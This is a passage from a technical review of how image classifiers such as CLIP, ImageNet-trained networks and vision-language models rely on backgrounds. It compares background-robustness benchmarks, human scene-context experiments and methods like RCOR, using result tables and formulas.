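The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table gives average results for some of the models tested.

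| Model | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, a filtered collection | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
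| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models and models trained on carefully filtered data had smaller drops. Adding more data alone didn't reliably help. These trends agree with the ImageNet-9 finding that better models rely less on backgrounds.

The more surprising claim is that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP on these photographs. The table supports this only weakly for the best CLIP models. Among models with about the same accuracy on the easy group, the ImageNet models' advantage ranges from less than one point to about five. Wang, Lin and colleagues also used a CLIP model to choose the groups, which makes the test harder for CLIP than for models that make different mistakes. That model has by far the largest drop. For this reason, they leave out its architecture and its training data when they study the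 effect of scale, but other CLIP models probably share some of its weaknesses.

A second difficulty is that the groups were chosen by CLIP's accuracy. The "easy" backgrounds are the ones on which it did well, and nobody counted how often each animal appears on them. The groups average 159 and 132 photographs per animal, so chance alone produces differences of five or six points between them, and picking the best and worst of several backgrounds makes these differences larger. Chance can't explain a drop of 30 points, but it can put blurry, distant or oddly posed photographs into the hard group, and those would be harder for every model.

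Rubinstein and colleagues found evidence of this. With the animals on plain gray, 8.5 points of the 15.0-point gap remained. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that keeps the background visible and takes an extra input marking the object's position. The marker reduced AlphaCLIP's gap only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

*Concept Regions Matter* attributes even less to the background. Its method divides a picture into regions with similar content, hides one region at a time from CLIP, and records how much the match with the predicted class weakens. If the important regions lie mostly outside the animal, the method attributes the mistake to the background. By this count, the background caused 6.23% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. Most mistakes confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

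CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven mistakes affected 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, calculated by multiplying each error rate by the share of errors due to the background. The background therefore accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups, or about a tenth. Based on the gray-background test, it would account for closer to two fifths.

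Both estimates may be inaccurate. Rubinstein and colleagues cropped and enlarged the animals when they removed the backgrounds, so some of the improvement may come from size, and their method may overestimate the background's effect. The hiding method may underestimate it. If a model looks mainly at a jaguar's spots and the grass only tips a close decision toward "cheetah", the mistake may count as one about the animal. Together, the two estimates make it likely that backgrounds explain less than half of the gap. CounterAnimal is nevertheless still used as a background test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for adjusting the internal features of image models, trains on the easy photographs and tests on the hard ones.

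Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested two models that combine CLIP with a language model. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points for MiniGPT-4 and 10.0 points for LLaVA 1.5, less than for most CLIP models. These smaller drops don't mean that adding a language model made the system more robust, because the two models' accuracy was only 48% and 40% on the easy group. They lost about 17% and 25% of their correct answers, compared with 18% for OpenAI's large CLIP.

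### Small objects and large backgrounds

*Concept Regions Matter* introduces COVAR, a replacement for CounterAnimal. An image-editing model placed each of 1,650 objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, producing 33,000 pictures. CLIP's accuracy on these pictures was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. It hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. These figures include any damage from the editing itself, because they compare edited pictures with unedited ones, as the comparison of Original with Mixed-Rand in ImageNet-9 does.

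COVAR also changes the object's size, angle and position. Shrinking the object increased reliance on the background the most. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, the share of mistakes driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. This fits Hermann and colleagues' results on the area a cue covers. Two background tests can therefore disagree simply because the objects in one are smaller.

Larger models had a less clear advantage in this comparison of 18 models than on CounterAnimal. The background caused about the same share of mistakes in large models as in small ones, with 14.0% for OpenAI's smallest CLIP and 15.9% for the most accurate model. But large models made fewer mistakes overall, so the background misled them on fewer pictures. It misled the smallest CLIP on 7.3% of all the pictures with new backgrounds and the most accurate model on 5.5%.

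### Two shortcuts at once

In a photograph of a street, a model can use other objects as well as the background to classify a car. UrbanCars includes both cues. The task is to distinguish urban cars from country cars, and in training both the scene and a second object beside the car usually match the label. Experiments on the dataset showed that training methods that suppress one of these shortcuts can make a network rely more on the other.

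The linear example of cows and camels shows how this can happen. Suppose a fence always appears with grass and never with sand, and is as strong a cue as the ground. The max-margin classifier then splits the background weight of 0.6 into 0.3 for the ground and 0.3 for the fence. If a researcher blanks out the ground in every picture and retrains the classifier, the fence gets the full 0.6. An odd-looking cow without a fence is still labeled "camel".

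Isolating the car removes both shortcuts at once. Rubinstein and colleagues report that this raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 87.2% to 100%, or to 95.2% when the program had to find the car without using the label. In their comparison, networks trained on UrbanCars with published methods had worst-group accuracies from 34.0% to 90.8%.

### Teaching CLIP the color rule

Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained pretrained CLIP models further on ColoredCOCO, a dataset that follows the design of COCO-on-Colours and tests on recombined colors. They used either ordinary classification training or CLIP's own method of matching pictures to captions. The captions named either the object alone or both the object and the color.

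Training with captions gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary training, even when the caption mentioned the color separately. Replacing CLIP's text component with a perfect one made little difference, so poor understanding of the captions doesn't explain the lack of advantage.

They support this result with a proof for a simplified, linear version of CLIP. Let the object cue have strength 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and let a less noisy background cue of strength $\mu_b$ match the caption almost always in training. If

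$$\mu_b \ge \frac{\sigma^2 + 2}{2},$$

the model mislabels at least about half of the images whose background contradicts the object. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a background cue 1.5 times as strong as the object cue is enough.

The ColoredCOCO experiment shows that web-scale pretraining doesn't prevent a model from learning a new shortcut when it is trained further on biased images. The experiment is weaker evidence about zero-shot CLIP, which never trains on the colored images and so can't learn from them to associate boats with dark green backgrounds.

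## Whether a model should ignore the background

Nearly every test so far counts any use of the background as a fault. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The label names the object, so a cow is a cow wherever it stands.
2. The features that make something a cow stay the same from place to place.
3. The link between cows and grass can change between training and use.
4. Therefore a good model ignores the background.

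The last step follows from the first three only if the object's own features are enough to identify it, and in many photographs they aren't. *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, by Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), gives the example of a keyboard so blurred that on its own it looks like a white blob. People can recognize it when the picture includes the desk and the rest of the office.

### Weighing the object against the background

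A single rule can handle both the blurred keyboard and the cow on the beach. Suppose the object is either a keyboard or a white tray. Let $o$ be its appearance and $b$ the background, and assume that the two are independent within each class. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{keyboard}\mid o,b)}{P(\text{tray}\mid o,b)} = \frac{P(o\mid \text{keyboard})}{P(o\mid \text{tray})}\times\frac{P(\text{keyboard}\mid b)}{P(\text{tray}\mid b)}.$$

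Suppose keyboards outnumber trays nine to one on desks, and the reverse is true on kitchen counters. In a sharp picture, the object's appearance alone might give odds of 1,000 to 1 for "keyboard." A kitchen counter in the background lowers the odds to 111 to 1, which still gives the right answer. In a blurred picture, the object's appearance might give odds of only 1.2 to 1, a probability of 55%. A desk in the background raises the odds to 10.8 to 1, or 92%.

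The rule that uses the background fails for a blurred keyboard on a kitchen counter, giving only a 12% probability that it is a keyboard. Using the background therefore helps only while desks continue to predict keyboards. If that link can reverse without warning and the goal is to limit the worst case, ignoring the background is the safe choice. If the link only weakens, giving the background less weight is better than ignoring it.

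Two papers propose ways to adjust how much a model relies on the background. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows that predictions from stable features can, under certain conditions, guide the use of unstable ones in a new setting without new labels. For example, a model could identify clearly visible cows by their shape, learn what ground cows stand on in the new place, and use that to recognize blurred cows. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) trains one model to predict which features are relevant in a given image and a second to use only those. This requires people to mark the relevant features in training images.

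### How people use scenes

People don't ignore backgrounds either. In *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013) showed 12 volunteers pictures of objects pasted onto scenes, each for 80 milliseconds, and asked them to type the object's name. The volunteers named 77.4% of the objects correctly when the scene matched, as with a priest in a church, and 56.0% when it didn't, as with a priest on a football field.

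The priest's robes also matched the colors of the church, which could have made him easier to recognize. A second experiment therefore used gray pictures and paired each scene with a matching and a mismatched object of similar shape, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp. Accuracy was 63.0% in matching scenes and 49.7% in mismatched ones. In two further experiments, marking the object's location did not significantly change the effect of the scene.

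These experiments have no neutral background, so they can't show whether matching scenes help or mismatched ones hurt. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) found both effects. People saw COCO objects either in the full photograph or in a tight box with everything else removed. They named 14% of the smallest objects correctly in the box and 4.7 times as many in the full photograph. For the largest objects, accuracy was 67% in the box and only 1.1 times that in the full photograph. When objects were pasted into photographs that didn't suit them, people did worse than with the box alone. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) also found that normal surroundings help people, especially with small objects, and that sufficiently strange surroundings are worse than none.

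The benefit of a matching background is not always detectable. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* found that people named objects better in matching scenes than in mismatched ones, but not significantly better than on scrambled backgrounds.

*Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition* (Wischnewski and Peelen, 2021) reports the closest human test to the blurred keyboard. Its 72 volunteers saw each image for 33 milliseconds and chose among eight categories. They were right for 76.7% of pixelated objects in their original scenes and 75.8% of intact objects on gray, so the scene made up for the lost detail. The volunteers received magnetic pulses to the brain during the task, which may have lowered both figures. Wischnewski and Peelen also describe an earlier experiment in which people recognized over 70% of degraded objects in their scenes and 37% of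 those shown alone.

Some of this advantage may come from guessing. *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* (Hollingworth and Henderson, 1998) repeated a well-known experiment in which people had detected objects better in scenes where the objects belonged. The advantage disappeared once the experiment controlled for people's tendency to report whatever a scene suggests. A classifier's correct guess still counts as correct, but if a model can score well by guessing from the scene, its score doesn't show that it combined the scene with the object.

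The human results also give little support for using plain colors. In *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition*, people named objects better in matching scenes than in mismatched ones, but backgrounds that preserved only the scene's colors had no such effect.

### Testing clear and corrupted objects

Benchmarks such as ImageNet-9 mainly measure how much relying on backgrounds hurts recognition. Ying and colleagues also measured how much ignoring backgrounds hurts it. They trained 170 networks on ColoredObject and 170 on SceneObject, then gave each network two tests. The first test used clear objects on mismatched backgrounds. The second used objects on their own class's background, but each object was first corrupted in one of 15 ways, such as motion blur, fog or low contrast, at five levels of severity.

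The networks that did better on one test usually did worse on the other. The correlation between the two accuracies was −0.94 on ColoredObject and −0.88 on SceneObject. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Training method | Colors: clear object, mismatched | Colors: corrupted object, matching | Scenes: clear object, mismatched | Scenes: corrupted object, matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
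| ERM | 29.1% | 95.2% | 35.4% | 71.9% |
| IRM | 31.7% | 94.2% | 34.3% | 71.0% |
| REx | 36.4% | 92.7% | 35.4% | 71.3% |
| Group DRO | 40.9% | 90.6% | 34.2% | 68.2% |
| Fish | 41.1% | 92.7% | 36.9% | 71.3% |
| MLDG | 36.5% | 93.3% | 36.6% | 72.3% |
| Ying and colleagues' augmentation | 43.0% | 92.0% | 36.8% | 73.9% |

On the colored-object data, every method that did better than ERM in the mismatched test did worse than ERM on corrupted objects. The pattern is much weaker on the scene-background data, where Group DRO and IRM did worse than ERM on both tests and MLDG did slightly better on both.

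### Factorization and feature weighting

Ying and colleagues propose that a network needs two properties to do well on both tests. Its internal features should be factorized, meaning they represent the object and the background along separate directions. Its answer should also depend strongly on the object and weakly on the background, so that the background can break ties.

They measure factorization in three ways:

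- **Linear probe:** A simple classifier receives the network's features for images that show only an object or only a background. It must pick the right one of 20 classes, ten of objects and ten of backgrounds. Low accuracy suggests that the two kinds of information overlap.
- **Similarity analysis:** The researchers compute the distance between the features of every pair of these images. They then correlate the distances with an ideal pattern of 0 within a class and 1 between classes.
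- **Geometric measure:** They average the features for each background over ten random objects and find the main directions along which these averages vary. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{var}_{fg\mid bg}}{\text{var}_{fg}},$$

where $\text{var}_{fg}$ is how much the features vary when the object changes, and $\text{var}_{fg\mid bg}$ is the part of that variation along the background directions. A score near 1 means that changing the object hardly affects the part of the features that represents the background.

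For the second property, they define the foreground-background perturbation score (FBPS). They replace the object in an image and record how far the network's features or output probabilities move, then do the same with the background:

$$\text{FBPS} = \delta_{fg} - \delta_{bg}.$$

A positive score means that changing the object has a larger effect than changing the background. As the score rose, accuracy increased on mismatched backgrounds and fell on corrupted objects. The average of the two accuracies was highest at an intermediate score.

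Ying and colleagues then used linear regression to predict each network's average accuracy over the two tests. They fitted the regression on 80% of the networks and checked it on the rest. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation that the regression explained.

| Information used | ColoredObject | SceneObject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| plus training method | 0.51 | 0.70 |
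| plus training method and factorization | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| plus training method and FBPS | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| all of these | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Factorization adds almost nothing once FBPS is known. FBPS almost directly measures what the mismatched test examines, since both depend on how a network responds to a change of background. Prediction was also easy because networks that differed only in their random starting point could fall on both sides of the split.

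To test for a causal effect, the researchers altered the features of ten ERM networks for each dataset. In one intervention, they rotated the features so that object and background information overlapped more. On SceneObject, factorization fell by 86% and accuracy on mismatched backgrounds fell by 18%, while accuracy on corrupted objects rose by 6%. On ColoredObject, accuracy on corrupted objects didn't change, because a linear classifier could identify the plain colors almost perfectly before and after the rotation.

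These results show that factorization matters for handling mismatched backgrounds, but not that models need it to use helpful backgrounds, since reducing it never lowered accuracy on corrupted objects.

In the other intervention, the researchers shrank the features tied to the object or the background by a factor of 64 and retrained the last layer. The effects went in the expected directions but were all under one percentage point on SceneObject. For example, shrinking the background features raised accuracy by 0.35 points on images with mismatched backgrounds and lowered it by 0.92 points on images with corrupted objects.

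Their own training method adds two kinds of images. One places an object on a random background from another image, and the network must name the object. The other blacks out the object, and the network must name the background. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha_1 \mathcal{L}_{fg} + \alpha_2 \mathcal{L}_{bg}, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.7$, Ying and colleagues' method averaged 67.5% over the two tests on ColoredObject, compared with 62.2% for ERM and 66.9% for Fish, the best existing method. On SceneObject it averaged 55.3%, compared with 53.7% for ERM and 54.1% for Fish. The gain over Fish is small, and Ying and colleagues picked $\alpha_1$ by comparing results on the two tests, which favors their method. The advantage was larger with a quarter of the training data, when their method reached 30.7% accuracy on SceneObject's mismatched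 backgrounds, compared with 26.3% for ERM.

### How much of the trade-off is built into the tests

A network that uses only the background would score 100% on the corrupted objects, because every background there matches the object's class. ERM came close to this on ColoredObject. It scored 95.2% on corrupted objects but only 87.2% on clear ones paired with colors as in training, even though the corrupted objects are harder to recognize.

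The formula used earlier for Models A and B shows what this does to the correlation. Suppose a model labels a share $q$ of images by their background. On the rest it recognizes clear objects with accuracy $a$ and corrupted ones with accuracy $c$. Its two scores are

$$\text{mismatched} = (1-q)\,a, \qquad \text{corrupted} = c + q\,(1-c).$$

As $q$ rises, the first score falls linearly and the second rises linearly. The two scores therefore have a correlation of exactly −1 across models that differ only in $q$, for any $a$ above 0 and $c$ below 1.

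Many of the 170 networks differ mainly in this way. Only 60 come from the six existing methods. The other 110 come from the new training method, with ten networks at each of 11 values of $\alpha_1$ from 0 to 1. This setting controls how much a network practices naming objects on random backgrounds rather than naming backgrounds. Across the averages of the six existing methods alone, the correlation is about −0.89 on ColoredObject but about +0.66 on SceneObject. Six averages are too few to establish a positive relationship, but they suggest that the strong negative correlation on scenes comes largely from varying $\alpha_1$.

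In defense of the result, a model could do well on both tests by using the background only when the object is unclear, but no method in the table did well on both. Ying and colleagues also found the trade-off on SceneObject with a vision transformer and with smaller training sets. But the ordinary training images contained no corrupted objects, so the networks had little chance to learn when an object is too unclear to rely on.

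### A test that could separate context from a shortcut

A better test would show each object both clear and corrupted, on matching and mismatched backgrounds. It would also include each object on a neutral background and each background without an object, as Wischnewski and Peelen did when they asked volunteers to guess what was missing from a scene.

Each background should also narrow down the possible classes without determining which one is correct. Suppose two classes share each background, as a keyboard and a computer mouse share a desk. The table shows how four simple models would score if they could recognize 90% of clear objects and 30% of corrupted ones.

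| Model | Clear, matching | Clear, mismatched | Corrupted, matching | Corrupted, mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only the background | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Uses only the object | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Follows the background half the time | 70% | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Uses the background only when it can't recognize the object | 95% | 90% | 65% | 30% |

A model that uses only the background can score at most 50% on corrupted objects, so a score of 65% requires information from the object as well. High accuracy on clear, mismatched images shows that the model ignores the background when it can recognize the object. With one background per class, a background-only model scores 100% on corrupted objects, so the test can't detect a benefit from combining object and background.

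In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) used a design close to this one. They used an image generator to replace objects in COCO photographs with others that suited the scene to different degrees, then added noise to the object, its surroundings or the whole picture. Six vision-language models had to name the object in a marked area. For objects that didn't suit the scene, accuracy rose steadily as noise hid more of the surroundings, so the scene had been distracting the models.

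With moderate noise on the object, accuracy on original objects fell from about 80% to 50%. Accuracy on replacements of a different type fell almost to zero, including for those closely related to the scene. This suggests that the models often named the most typical object for the place, such as a laptop in an office. Guessing from the scene alone would produce the same pattern as combining information from the scene and the object. A researcher could distinguish the two by checking how often a model names the original object when that object is missing. COOCo allows this check because it includes a version of each original photograph with the object removed.

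Even a normal scene can make an object harder for a model to recognize. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the model LLaVA recognized 62% of objects in full scenes and 71% with the background removed.

### Recognizing the object first, then adding context

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, keep the two sources of evidence apart until the end. Their method, RCOR, needs no background labels:

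1. A detector that doesn't know the classes draws boxes around likely objects and gives each box $k$ a score $w_k$ for how much it looks like an object.
2. A classifier labels each cropped box and, separately, the full image. Let $p_k$ be its confidence in the label for box $k$ and $p_F$ its confidence in the label for the full image.
3. The method picks the box with the highest $w_k p_k$. It uses that box's label if $w_k p_k > w_1 p_F$, where $w_1$ is the highest object score in the image. Otherwise it uses the label for the full image.

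Confidence in the crop would be low for a blurred keyboard, so the office background could determine the answer, but high for a sharp keyboard on a kitchen counter. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks and for SigLIP 2, a newer version of Google's SigLIP, used without further training. Hard ImageNet contains ImageNet photographs whose backgrounds are strongly linked to the class.

| Test images | Model | Full image | Crop only | RCOR |
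| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| CounterAnimal, easy group | SigLIP 2 | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| CounterAnimal, hard group | SigLIP 2 | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ObjectNet | SigLIP 2 | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| Hard ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| Spawrious | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | ResNet-50 | 88.5% | 92.1% | 91.4% |

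RCOR beat both the full image and the crop on the first four tests. Janouskova and colleagues attribute part of the gain on ordinary images to the way combining any two predictions averages out errors. On Hard ImageNet, the detector often failed to find the right object.

Part of the benefit of cropping may again come from enlarging the object. For a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet, the detector's crops raised accuracy on ObjectNet from 25.7% to 39.3%, but cropping every picture to its center raised it to 37.5%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the center crop helped much less than the detector's crops (13.8% compared with 30.0%).

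On Spawrious and Waterbirds, the crop alone did better than RCOR. RCOR picks the more confident of two labels, and a network trained on backgrounds strongly linked to the classes can give the full image a wrong label with high confidence. RCOR did better than the crop on FungiTastic, a collection of mushroom photographs in which the background is useful evidence, since many species grow only in certain habitats. There a ConvNeXt scored 47.6% on full images, 45.0% on crops and 48.2% with RCOR.
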